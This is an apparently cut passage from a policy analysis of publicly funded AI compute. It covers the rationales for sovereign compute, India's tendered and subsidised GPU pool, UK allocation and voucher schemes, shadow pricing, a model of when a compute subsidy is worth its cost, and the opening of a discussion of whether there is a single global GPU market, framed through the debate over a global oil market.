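The World Bank doubts that subsidies solve the problem, because they do not increase the supply of chips. *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress, calls them a short-term strategy that moves the cost to taxpayers. It also warns that strict eligibility rules may favour established start-ups and prestigious universities, which already have some access to compute. During a shortage, other customers cannot rent the GPUs that a government reserves for researchers. Customers may also be wasting much of the compute they already have.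 The io.net employee cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters whose GPUs were busy only 5% of the time on average.

Supporters can answer that small users often lose out because of contract terms, which a government can change without adding chips. Neoclouds avoid short rentals to small firms partly because lenders are reluctant to finance such contracts, but a government can borrow on its own credit. It could lease 500 GPUs for three years and rent them to 19 companies in turn for eight weeks each. If the GPUs sat idle a fifth of the time, it would have to charge 25% more per hour than it paid to break even. The usual price gap between short and long contracts is larger than that, so the scheme might cover its costs.

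It would not help a researcher with no budget. The argument for helping that researcher is the usual argument for funding science, that most people who benefit from the results never pay for them.

### Skills, firms and tax revenue

The owner of a data centre counts only its own returns when deciding whether to build. The treasury also gains, and local start-ups, universities and workers may too. Private companies therefore build less than would be best for the country, and the state should pay for some of the shortfall. The World Bank accepts this reasoning in principle, and adds that investors hold back most where returns are uncertain or far off.

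Its main example is Virginia, where the data-centre industry accounted for nearly 15,000 direct jobs in 2018 and brought in about $600 million in state and local taxes. Those figures come from the Northern Virginia Technology Council, a trade association, and Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres. Private companies built that cluster, so the example is weak evidence for what a publicly funded one would bring.

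Data centres also compete with other businesses for electricity and land. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have temporarily paused new construction to relieve their power grids. A government that attracts a data centre with cheap power and a tax holiday may hand most of the benefit to the owner, as Christoph points out. The World Bank describes compute as "highly tradable", so firms can rent it from another country and still gain from using AI.

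Whether domestic compute builds skills and new firms depends a lot on whether the country has enough users for it. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a study for the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, examines this for the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which the European Commission wants to train and run frontier (the most advanced) models. The study maps built and planned clusters of more than 30,000 GPUs in the United States and Europe and sorts them by who uses them. Leading AI labs either build their own clusters or act as anchor customers, which commit in advance to use most of someone else's cluster. Other clusters rent to many customers on demand.

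Only the leading labs have enough frontier work to fill a gigafactory, and Sieker counts just one in Europe, the French company Mistral. By October 2025, developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a common threshold for large models. American labs had trained 28 of them and Mistral two. Mistral may not need a gigafactory, because it had already agreed to use a campus in France that the neocloud Fluidstack plans to expand to a gigawatt.

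Sieker thinks Europe should plan for many smaller customers instead. The gigafactories would then compete with the EU's own AI Factories for users and with neoclouds on price. Neoclouds are often cheaper, and some leading ones, including Nebius and Nscale, are European, so customers can already choose a European supplier. If demand grew more slowly than planned, the gigafactories could stand partly idle. Sieker wants bidders to submit demand estimates backed by evidence such as letters of intent, and to offer technical support that sets them apart from neoclouds.

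Compute is only one of three reasons Sieker gives for Europe's small share of frontier models. The others are legal limits on training data and a shortage of researchers. In 2022, 57% of the world's top AI researchers worked in the United States, compared with 16% in Britain, France and Germany combined.

Supporters of the gigafactories can reply that the market has changed since Sieker wrote. A public cluster would have found tenants easily during the shortage of early 2026, although November's fall in rents makes idle capacity a concern again. Even full machines would not be enough to prove this argument. If an American lab rented a whole gigafactory, Europe would get construction work, rent and some tax, but most of the new skills and products would probably appear elsewhere. Such tenants can also leave. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project in 2026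 on its own initiative.

The European Commission has since partly addressed Sieker's criticism. Its proposed act would use public purchasing to create customers for European providers, and would also support new data centres.

### Sensitive data under national law

Some data, such as medical records, court files and military plans, should be subject only to the law of the country it comes from. Laws such as the US CLOUD Act apply to data that a foreign company stores outside its home country, so governments need domestic compute to process such data. AI has strengthened this argument, because a hospital or ministry that uses AI on its records has to send them to wherever the model runs.

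Buyers can now get much of this protection without state-funded GPUs. Meinhardt and colleagues group Microsoft, Google and Amazon's products into three tiers. In the lightest tier, the American company runs the service but adds technical controls, and customers of one Microsoft product can keep their own encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to contest any order to suspend their European services and to pay compensation for unlawful disclosures. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret these promises as an admission that American law still applies.

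In the middle tier, a local company operates the service. In France, the defence company Thales controls one such operator, S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Another, Bleu, is a joint venture of French telecoms and IT firms and uses Microsoft's technology. The strictest products run on machines with no connection to the provider's global network and mostly serve defence and intelligence agencies.

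Governments do not have to store their data at home. Estonia has kept a backup of its critical data in Luxembourg since 2017, on hardware that Estonia owns. The two countries agreed to give the site the same rights as an embassy. The World Bank suggests such "data embassies" for small countries.

Defenders of domestic compute can reply that the commercial products cost more than ordinary cloud services and still depend on foreign technology. Some governments also want their own models for confidential work. Swiss public institutions trained the Apertus model using more than 10 million GPU-hours of public supercomputer time, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

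Domestic compute clearly helped there, but the job did not need much of it. JUPITER's 24,000 chips provide 10 million GPU-hours in about 17 days. The argument also applies only to sensitive data, and the Commission's proposal would have each member state determine which public services need which level of protection. The argument supports a modest amount of capacity under a trusted operator, much less than a gigafactory.

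### A counterweight to the large cloud companies

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, and several of them also sell AI models. These companies could favour their own products over those of the start-ups that rent compute from them. The World Bank observes that start-ups which train models have little choice of supplier. Public compute would give start-ups and researchers another supplier, which should reduce the large companies' market power.

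Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts about public compute for *Computing Commons*, their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They are sympathetic to public compute but warn that it can backfire. A government that fills a national cluster with Nvidia's chips adds to Nvidia's sales, and vouchers for commercial cloud services may subsidise the incumbents. Sovereign programmes also hold too little of the world's AI compute to put much pressure on its largest owners.

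Regulators have more direct tools. The EU's Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations under its Digital Markets Act that could place two cloud providers under stricter competition rules.

The European Commission argues that switching rules help customers leave a provider but do not bring new providers into the market. Davies and Vipra think public compute can do more if governments attach conditions to it. They recommend fitting purchases into a wider industrial strategy, considering conditions on users and insulating the programme from industry lobbying. A government might, for example, buy from a smaller chip designer or require users to publish the models they train. But most existing programmes mainly serve researchers, so there is little evidence yet on whether public compute can make the commercial market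 more competitive.

### The companies that sell sovereignty

Nvidia has helped promote these arguments to governments. Meinhardt and colleagues call the company "a primary driver and beneficiary" of the term AI sovereignty. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, and he repeated this to governments in Dubai a few months later. By June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. These data centres come as a ready-made package of chips, networking and software, and Nvidia says some can be running within 90 days. Local telecoms companies often operate them.

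Nvidia also gives governments advice on policy. Tarre (2026), in *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments*, reports the five elements of a national AI strategy that the company set out in July:

- treating AI as an economic and security priority
- training a workforce
- building models on local data
- supporting domestic AI companies
- creating locally owned AI factories

Nvidia adds that a country that hosts its own models can keep them subject only to local law. The company does not mention that whether the country can buy the chips depends on American export rules. Nvidia has a commercial motive, since sales to governments make it less dependent on the hyperscalers.

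*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, by Yew, Creasey and colleagues, compares this campaign with the oil industry in the twentieth-century Middle East. They read Nvidia's blog posts about sovereignty from 2019 to December 2025 alongside histories of companies such as Aramco. Aramco, then owned by American firms, called its work in Saudi Arabia a partnership and said it was helping to build a modern nation. It hired historians and political scientists to tell that story, which also suited the Saudi monarchy. Nvidia likewise talks of partnership, national leadership and training. Yew and colleagues argue that companies that sell sovereignty in this way also get to define what it means.

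The most useful comparison Yew and colleagues make with the oil industry concerns skills. Oil companies trained local people to operate particular vendors' machinery but kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalising their oil. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, and some of what they learn applies only to its products. Customers that use its AI software in production also need a licence, which starts at $4,500 per GPU per year, or $45 million a year for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Yew and colleagues suggest that governments check how much of the training would still be useful with another supplier's equipment.

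The comparison has limits, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies went abroad to extract a resource, whereas AI companies go to sell their products. A study of company rhetoric also cannot show how much governments would have spent without that rhetoric. European countries set up EuroHPC in 2018, five years before Huang's speech in Paris, and Meinhardt and colleagues think the companies are responding to real needs. Some developers, for instance, first got access to GPUs through these projects. Nvidia has probably had more influence on what governments buy than on their decision to spend.

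Companies other than Nvidia also have an interest in sovereign compute. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign cloud services to keep European customers from leaving. OpenAI had 18 projects under its "OpenAI for Countries" programme in June 2026, and it presents them as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI.

Domestic companies gain too. *Why Westminster must treat compute as critical national infrastructure* (Boost, 2026) urges Britain to protect itself from foreign suppliers. Boost runs Civo, a British cloud company that would benefit from such a policy. Some of the critics also have ties to the industry. Stanford HAI discloses funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of its survey's four authors is a consultant to Google. The arguments may still be right, but governments need evidence for them from people who are not selling the equipment.

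### Which aims need a low price

Most of these programmes' aims do not require governments to charge below-market rates for compute. The table splits two of the arguments because each has parts that call for different policies.

| Aim | What achieves it | Price below the market rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep services running if a foreign supplier cuts access | Domestic ownership and operation | Not needed |
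| Keep sensitive data under national law | A domestic operator, usually on national soil | Not needed |
| Tax revenue and jobs from data centres | Location | Not needed |
| Local skills and new firms | Local users | Sometimes |
| Compute for small firms that providers turn away | Short contracts for small amounts | Not needed |
| Compute for researchers who cannot pay | A subsidy | Needed |
| More competition among cloud providers | New independent suppliers | Not needed, and possibly harmful |

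A government that wants a compute reserve for emergencies could rent it out at the market rate in normal times and keep the right to take it back. That would also bring in revenue to replace ageing chips.

These aims can still cost taxpayers money. Quartz notes that the large cloud companies could supply the same capacity for less than governments pay to build it. To get customers for the domestic service, the government has to cover the difference or require some of them to use it. A hospital required by law to use a domestic operator will pay what the operator charges, so the cost moves from the compute budget to the health budget.

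Low-priced compute helps build skills and new firms only if it attracts users who would otherwise have gone without it. A start-up that would have rented the same GPUs anyway saves money but learns nothing extra.

Low prices on a subsidised national cluster could reduce competition. Amazon could lose a few start-up customers to the cluster without much harm, but a small domestic cloud company may depend on them and would be the first to go out of business.

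## How publicly funded compute is priced and shared out

A non-commercial price is one that a government sets to serve a public aim, such as giving researchers access to GPUs, rather than to cover costs or earn a return. It can be zero. When the price is below the market rate, applicants usually request more GPU-hours than a programme has, so officials ration them through expert panels, eligibility rules, caps and lotteries.

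Davies and Vipra group public compute by how governments supply it: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller facilities, and money that users spend at commercial providers. Price is a separate choice, because a government can give away time on its own supercomputer or sell it.

| Method | Who pays | Who sets the price | What replaces price in deciding who gets compute |
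|---|---|---|---|
| Free allocation | Taxpayers | Government, at zero | Expert review and caps |
| Tendered rate with a subsidy | User and taxpayers | Lowest bidder, less a government discount | Eligibility rules and committee approval |
| Vouchers for commercial providers | Taxpayers, often with a share from the user | Commercial provider | A fixed budget, scored applications or a ballot |
| Sale at cost | User | State operator, from its accounts | A queue when demand is high |
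| Sale at market rates by a state owner | User | The market | Nothing, unless the owner favours some customers |

Users pay a non-commercial price under the first three methods. The last two can still serve aims that do not depend on a low price, such as keeping data under national law.

### Free allocation by expert review

The UK gives start-ups free time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national pool that includes the Isambard-AI and Dawn supercomputers. The government's Sovereign AI unit offers each start-up up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to its *Procurement* page. That is worth about $3.9 million at November's median posted price for an H100. The unit judges applicants on their relevance to UK capability, path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and need for a lot of compute. A separate route for researchers offers 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months but no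 cash, according to Startup Mag.

Start-ups requested 67 million GPU-hours in three months, according to the UK government's Sovereign AI unit (*We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). They submitted just over 200 applications, so the average request was about a third of a million GPU-hours, or $1.3 million at the same H100 price. The unit responded by doubling the compute available to start-ups, but its announcement does not give the new total, so it is unclear what share of the requests the government can meet.

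Academic services have run this kind of review for longer. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with operators and policymakers at seven British organisations. At two of the services, staff open a call and check the hardware each applicant wants, a committee decides, and applicants hear back months later. One of the two, DiRAC, which serves theoretical physics and cosmology, assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the science and the need for computing separately. Operators said that reviews took 60 to 100 person-hours. That staff time is worth little compared with the machines, so the delay is probably the bigger problem, especially in AI, where an idea can be out of date before a decision arrives.

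Some programmes approve small requests quickly and keep full review for large ones, as the US National Science Foundation does when it shares out research computers through its ACCESS programme. ACCESS also gives researchers credits, which they convert into time on different machines at exchange rates based on benchmarks, so an hour on a faster machine uses more credits. The credits act as a price inside the programme, but the exchange rates reflect the machines' speed, not demand for them.

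Review favours applicants who are good at writing proposals. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the time, according to Allen and Taufer. This must partly reflect where computing researchers work, but proposals also take staff time, and smaller universities have fewer people to help with them.

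### India's tender and subsidised rate

Private companies own the GPUs in India's pool, so pricing starts with a tender. Cloud companies bid an hourly rate for each chip type and rental length, from on-demand to a year, and the lowest bid becomes the reference rate. Approved companies stay on the list for 36 months, according to NeGD (2025), the government's digital agency, and can add new chips and revise their rates during that time.

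In February 2025 a minister told India's upper house of parliament that the average bid was ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, or ₹150 for the more powerful chips (Rajya Sabha, 2025). A month later, companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at the lowest rates, according to a second parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The government pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill.

The table shows the price of one H100 at each stage of this process. Prices are for the SXM version, the usual choice for training, and are converted at 88 rupees to the dollar.

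| Stage | Rupees per hour | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest on-demand bid, January 2025 | 170 | 1.93 |
| Rate on the government's portal, March 2026 | 153 | 1.74 |
| Paid by the government at 40% | 61 | 0.70 |
| Paid by the user | 92 | 1.04 |

The March rate comes from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, which lists a server of eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour. The ₹92 the user pays matches the figure the IT minister gave parliament in July 2025 (Lokmat Times, 2025).

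Officials more often quote ₹65 an hour, the average subsidised rate across the whole pool. In February 2026 the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, said that more than 38,000 "high-end" GPUs were available at that price. The website veda.ng points out that only the smaller chips are that cheap. A B200 costs ₹323 an hour before the subsidy and ₹194 after it.

The official discounts are also hard to trust. An annex to the tender results, also from the Press Information Bureau, lists the market price of a single H100 SXM as ₹480 an hour, but that of a server with eight of them as ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per chip. The lowest bid, ₹170 per chip, is therefore 65% below the first price and 88% below the second. The second price is about $16, but on-demand H100s cost $2.50 to $3.00 an hour elsewhere in the second quarter of 2025. The bid was 23% to 36% below those rates.

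Each price on the list comes from a separate bid, so prices do not follow the value of the chips. In March 2026 a server with four H200s cost ₹1,020 an hour and one with eight cost ₹1,125. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, rented in a server of eight, cost nearly three times as much as one with 80. Users who choose by price will therefore sometimes pick the more powerful chip.

Applicants for GPUs register on the portal, draft a bill from the rate list and apply for the subsidy. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) lists the eligible applicants as recognised start-ups with AI experience, small firms, government bodies, and researchers with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or equivalent citations. The portal approves requests under 5,000 GPU-hours automatically once a month, and a committee reviews larger ones.

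A start-up that wants 64 H100s for a week needs 10,752 GPU-hours. It would pay about $11,200 and the government about $7,500, compared with about $42,000 at November's median posted price. But the request exceeds 5,000 GPU-hours, so the start-up has to wait for the committee. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, argues that start-ups save money under the subsidy but lose time.

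Government bodies have been the largest group of users of the India AI Mission's GPU pool, with 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026. Start-ups and small firms had 46 and researchers or academia had 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). The pool reserves no share for universities, the IT ministry's most senior official told The New Indian Express (*10,571 GPUs available for education institutes in TN to train students*). This makes it poorly suited to teaching, because a class needs GPUs every week and the ministry approves access project by project.

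Indian experts disagree about who should get priority for publicly funded GPUs. In Singh's interviews for *India's AI compute race*, the head of a research company at the Indian Institute of Science said that allocating them first come, first served would favour institutions with staff to write proposals. He wanted small, easily obtained allocations for some researchers and more for start-ups that show results. A consultant at EY India wanted to concentrate the GPUs on a few strong teams, because frontier models benefit from scale. Small grants suit a programme meant to spread skills, but producing a frontier model requires a few large ones.

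The terms are less clear for companies that build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, in Outlook Business, cites a person close to the scheme who said the government pays these companies' whole compute bill. But according to press reports collected by veda.ng, the government covered only 40% of the bill for Sarvam AI, the best-known of them. The full bill was ₹2.47 billion ($28 million) for 4,096 H100s over six months. That works out at about ₹138 per GPU-hour, almost exactly the lowest six-month bid of ₹139, so the reported figures are plausible. In return for the subsidy, the government reportedly received debt that may convert into 1 to 2% of the company.

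### Vouchers for commercial providers

A voucher gives the user money to spend on compute at a commercial provider, which charges its own price. In July 2026 the UK government opened a pilot for small and medium-sized firms, the *Cloud access call* (2026), and gave them one week to apply. It offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 each in credits at approved cloud companies. An award of £400,000 would buy roughly 135,000 H100-hours at November's median price.

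Assessors score each application on national benefit, likely impact, deliverability and "additionality", the difference public support would make. If there are far too many applications, the department filters them by national benefit and deliverability and then holds a ballot. The ballot spares officials from making fine distinctions between good proposals, and better writing does not improve a firm's chances once it has passed the filter.

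Chinese cities usually subsidise only part of a firm's computing costs. Beijing set aside 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million) to cover up to 30% of those costs, and Shenzhen set aside 500 million yuan (about $70 million) to cover up to 50%. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites a 2024 source for these budgets. At the maximum rates, Beijing's budget would support about 333 million yuan of compute a year and Shenzhen's 1 billion. Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes.

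Vouchers preserve more of the market's incentives than free allocation does. A firm with £400,000 of credits gets more hours if it picks a cheaper chip or provider, and a firm that pays half the bill has a reason not to waste GPU-hours. The government also does not have to choose hardware. But a voucher does not guarantee a set amount of compute. If rents rise 38%, as they did for one-year H100 contracts between October 2025 and March 2026, the same voucher buys 28% fewer hours, and it may buy none if providers sell out.

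The Takshashila Institution wants India to switch to vouchers, which users could spend at any compliant provider in return for publishing their models and datasets. This would probably shorten the wait but cost the government much more per hour. At November's median price of $3.92 (about ₹345) for an H100, the government would have to pay ₹253 instead of ₹61 to keep the user's price at ₹92. India's tender keeps the public cost low because suppliers have agreed to charge less than half the median price, so they may prefer other customers when they have a choice.

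### Sale at cost and at market rates

A public operator that sells compute at cost sets its hourly price by dividing the total cost of its machines by the hours it expects to sell. The eight-week rental scheme described in the previous section would work this way. Users pay the full cost, and taxpayers lose money only if the operator sells fewer hours than it expected.

The cost of a chip-hour depends on how many hours customers use. At $50 billion per gigawatt and 480 GB300s to the megawatt, each chip needs about $104,000 of investment. Spread over five years, that is $2.97 an hour if customers use the chips 80% of the time and $4.76 if they use them half the time, before electricity, staff and interest. An operator that prices at cost has to raise its price when demand is weak, which drives away more customers. When demand is strong, it charges too little and needs a queue. Private providers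 instead cut prices when demand is weak and raise them when it is strong.

"Cost" can also mean several things. If a grant paid for the building and the chips, an operator that charges only for electricity and staff can say it sells at cost, even though the price is heavily subsidised.

A state owner that sells compute at market rates needs no queue, because customers who value it at less than its price do not buy it. Humain, the Saudi state company, could rent out its GPUs this way and still keep some for national users. The public would then benefit from the profit or from the reserved share. The preliminary agreement on chips for the UAE also reserves a share, giving G42 a fifth of the chips regardless of what others would pay.

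Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a state owner charges a commercial price. Borrowing costs take up much of a neocloud's margin, so a government that lends cheaply to its own company can match or undercut a neocloud without an obvious loss. A fair test is whether the price would still cover costs if the company had to borrow on its own credit.

### The shadow price of a rationed pool

The shadow price is the price at which demand would equal the available capacity if the owner sold the compute instead of rationing it. A pool of 10,000 chips running all day for an average month of 730 hours supplies 7.3 million GPU-hours. Suppose users want 20 − 5P million GPU-hours a month at a price of P dollars per GPU-hour, so they would ask for 20 million if compute were free and none at $4. Demand would then equal capacity at a shadow price of $2.54 per GPU-hour.

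At a subsidised price of $0.80, users request 20 − 5 × 0.80 = 16 million GPU-hours. The pool can serve 46% of that. To find the shadow price, set demand equal to supply:

20 − 5P = 7.3, so P = 12.7 ÷ 5 = $2.54.

The $1.74 difference between the two prices is a subsidy per GPU-hour to whoever gets the compute. Over 7.3 million GPU-hours a month, it totals $12.7 million, which does not appear in any budget if the state owns the chips.

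The waste caused by the low price depends on who gets the hours. In this example, the hours that users request at $0.80 are worth between $0.80 and $4.00 to them, or $2.40 on average. If the programme chooses among requests at random, the hours it hands out are also worth $2.40 on average. At a price of $2.54, only users who value an hour at $2.54 or more would buy, and the average value would be $3.27. Random choice therefore loses 87 cents of value an hour, or about $6.4 million a month.

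That comparison measures value by what users would pay, but a researcher with no budget would pay nothing for work that might benefit thousands of people. Random allocation would match the market if the chosen projects benefited other people by an average of 87 cents an hour more than the paying users' projects would. With a good review panel, the difference could be smaller, because the panel can pick out the more valuable projects. The argument for non-commercial prices depends on whether public benefits are large enough and whether panels can recognise them.

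Rationing also distorts requests. If the programme gives everyone 46% of what they ask for, a team that needs 1,000 GPU-hours has an incentive to ask for about 2,200. If every team does this, requests rise to 35 million GPU-hours and the programme can serve only 21% of them. Large totals such as Britain's 67 million GPU-hours should therefore not be read as demand at any particular price, even if every applicant was honest. To estimate a shadow price, officials would need to know how requests change with price. They could find out by charging different groups different rates.

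### Idle capacity

India has had the opposite problem, with approved users leaving chips unused. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reports that only a fifth of the portal's GPUs were in use in early March 2026, and attributes this to long deployment times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. According to Economic Times figures repeated by veda.ng, suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, the government had assigned 12,638 of them to users, and users were running 7,418.

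The Takshashila Institution gives a higher figure, 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, and perhaps counts assigned chips as used. The pool had passed 45,000 GPUs by June, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), but in August the IT ministry's top official said the ministry had allocated 10,571 so far.

In theory, a pool with spare chips is charging more than the shadow price of its compute. But price cannot fully explain India's spare chips, because commercial providers elsewhere had sold out of on-demand H100s in the same month. The rules and the waiting probably kept out people who would have paid ₹92. Some start-ups may also have been unable to afford a large training run even at the subsidised rate.

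Chips that the programme does not use may not be idle, since the suppliers own them and can rent them to others. In October 2026 officials acknowledged weak uptake, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Suppliers may now sell capacity to foreign companies at commercial rates.

The government also plans to buy five years of time on 10,000 chips in advance, or up to 438 million GPU-hours. This would cost about ₹67 billion at the portal's on-demand H100 rate. The mission's whole compute budget is ₹45.6 billion, so the government would need a much lower rate, cheaper chips or more money. It would also have to pay for hours that nobody uses, a loss that suppliers bear under the current system.

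### Resale and evaluation

Subsidised prices give users an incentive to resell compute. In the worked example, a user who bought GPU-hours at $0.80 each could resell them for up to $2.54. Programmes that want to prevent this can forbid resale or tie the compute to a project. India ties compute to projects, and the portal's register of users, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, lists each applicant's supplier, chip type, project duration and the date by which use must start. India's suppliers cannot offer foreign customers the subsidised price. The UK's cloud call has no explicit rule on resale, but users must accept operating procedures and can be prosecuted for breaking them.

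A ban on resale keeps the subsidy with the people it was meant for, but also stops compute from moving to better uses. A team that finishes early has no reason to give up its remaining hours. A programme could let teams return unused hours for credit towards a later project, which would free the chips for others without letting anyone profit from the subsidy.

Governments know little about what their compute achieves. Zachariadis and colleagues found that operators record occupancy (the resources a job reserves) but not utilisation (the useful work it does). A user who reserves 64 chips for 24 hours but computes for only six appears in the records as a heavy user. Charging for reservations also encourages people to reserve too much time. No UK operator could release anonymised job records in time, so the researchers ran simulations based on American data. In these, simple scheduling rules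 came close to the best possible schedule once tuned. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about which projects get compute, and better scheduling software would not resolve it.

Published returns on public supercomputers are high. One evaluation found that a British research programme produced benefits worth 6.5 to 19.5 times its cost, and the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, reports benefits of 9 times the cost. But the studies use different methods, as Zachariadis and colleagues point out, and they cover scientific computing in general, so they offer little guidance on whether AI start-ups should get free GPUs.

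India's official figures are too inconsistent for an evaluation. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. Sarvam's 4,096 chips alone would use about 18 million in six months. The portal lists a total allocated subsidy of ₹13.3 billion, but 9.3 million hours would cost only ₹3 billion even if every chip were a B200 and the government paid the full price. The count of GPU-hours probably leaves out the foundation models. The allocated subsidy also can't be read as spending, since the IndiaAI Mission had received only ₹4 billion in total by February 2026.

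The UK's cloud pilot is better designed because the department expects both successful and unsuccessful applicants to take part in surveys and interviews, so it can compare the two groups. If it uses the ballot, the comparison will be especially informative, because chance, not merit, will have decided who won. Twenty projects are too few to detect anything but a large effect, so the government would need to repeat the pilot.

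### When a subsidy is worth its cost

Qian and colleagues built a mathematical model of one way in which a compute subsidy could help consumers. In it, one company owns a foundation model. Two rival firms, such as two makers of legal software, pay it to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. They then sell the resulting products to the public. The main assumptions are:

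- A firm that supplies V units of cleaned data gets a product of quality α + V, where α is the quality of the original model.
- The model's owner spends c<sub>F</sub>V² on compute, and the firm spends c<sub>V</sub>V² on cleaning the data, so each extra unit costs more than the last.
- A firm sells more if its price falls or its quality rises, partly by taking customers from its rival.
- The owner sets its prices first. The firms then choose how much data to use and, after that, what to charge.
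- The government pays a fixed share of the owner's compute costs.

In this model, a subsidy always benefits consumers because it lowers the price of fine-tuning, so the firms use more data and their products improve. Qian and colleagues call a subsidy cost-effective only if consumers gain more than the government spends. That happens only when compute and data cleaning are already fairly cheap, with c<sub>F</sub> + 2c<sub>V</sub> below a threshold. If either is expensive, the firms barely increase their use of data, and the government pays mostly for work they would have done anyway.

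The general formula for the threshold is long, but if customers never switch between the two firms, the model is easy to solve by hand and the threshold is exactly 1. The table shows this case with α = 0 and c<sub>V</sub> = 0.3, with amounts in the model's own units.

| Compute cost c<sub>F</sub> | Subsidy rate | Consumers' gain | Government's spending | Gain per unit spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
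| 0.2 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1.81 | 2.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

With cheap compute, the subsidy's benefits stop covering its cost at a rate of about 54%. Qian and colleagues prove that in the full model, too, the net benefit first rises with the subsidy rate, then falls, and eventually becomes a loss. Very high rates lead firms to fine-tune far more than the improvement is worth. The model is therefore a reason to be wary of free compute for commercial users, but it can't be used to judge whether India's 40% or Shenzhen's 50% is too high, because nobody has measured c<sub>F</sub> and c<sub>V</sub> for real firms.

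Some of the assumptions make subsidies look worse than they may be. The test counts only consumers' gains and leaves out company profits, new skills and research that others can build on, which are the main reasons governments give for these programmes. Other assumptions make subsidies look better. In the model, the owner can always buy more compute at a rising cost, so one user's GPU-hours never come at another's expense. The model also assumes that answering customers' queries adds no compute costs.

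Cheaper GPUs will not lead a legal-software firm to train much more if it needs months of lawyers' time to prepare its documents. Help with cleaning the data may do such a firm more good than another block of GPU-hours.

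## Whether there is a single global compute market

A government programme that makes GPUs cheap in one country can change rents in another only if customers or suppliers can move between the two. Since the 1980s, economists have debated whether there is a single global oil market, and their tests also work for GPU rental, with some changes.

### Two tests for a coherent market

In a single market, the same good sells for the same price everywhere, after adjusting for transport costs and quality differences, because buyers and sellers can switch. Economists call this the law of one price. If prices differ between two places, traders buy where the good is cheap and sell where it is expensive. This arbitrage narrows the gap until it is no larger than the cost of moving the good.

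Prices P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> in two places pass the gap test if

|P<sub>A</sub> − P<sub>B</sub> − q| ≤ t,

where q is the extra amount buyers would pay for better quality in A, and t is the cost of switching from one place to the other.

Suppose an H100 rents for $3.40 an hour in Frankfurt and $3.00 in Oregon. The Frankfurt cluster has a better network, worth $0.20 an hour to customers, and moving the work costs $0.30 an hour. The network accounts for $0.20 of the price gap, and the remaining $0.20 is less than the cost of moving, so nobody gains by leaving Frankfurt. If the Frankfurt price rose to $3.80, the unexplained gap would be $0.60 and customers should move to Oregon. If a gap that large lasted for months, it would mean that Frankfurt and Oregon were separate markets.

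The co-movement test examines whether prices move together over time. According to *The Dynamics of Crude Oil Price Differentials*, similar crudes keep a roughly constant price difference in a global oil market, whereas in a regional one each price responds to shocks on its own. Economists often check this with cointegration tests, which detect whether prices that wander individually still return to a stable relationship with each other.

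Two places can pass the co-movement test without being in the same market. Most rental companies buy Nvidia's chips, so a rise in Nvidia's prices would push up rents in Frankfurt and Oregon even if no customer could switch between them. If a shock in Frankfurt, such as a power failure, moved rents in Oregon, that would be stronger evidence of a single market.

A market can be coherent without being competitive, since a cartel or a single seller can charge one high price worldwide. *Is the World Oil Market "One Great Pool"?* (Rodriguez and Williams, 1993) acknowledges this about oil. A market can also be coherent without being liquid, meaning easy to trade in quickly without moving the price, because a good that rarely changes hands can still sell for the same price everywhere. Low prices are not evidence of coherence. If a country's GPUs are very cheap and foreigners cannot rent them, the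 low price is a sign of a divided market.

### The dispute over oil

The economist Morris Adelman (1984) wrote in *International Oil Agreements* that "the world oil market, like the world ocean, is one great pool." If he was right, a shortage anywhere raises the price everywhere, and an importer gains nothing by seeking out "secure" suppliers. Many governments acted as though he was wrong in the 1970s and early 1980s, when they negotiated special supply arrangements with particular exporters.

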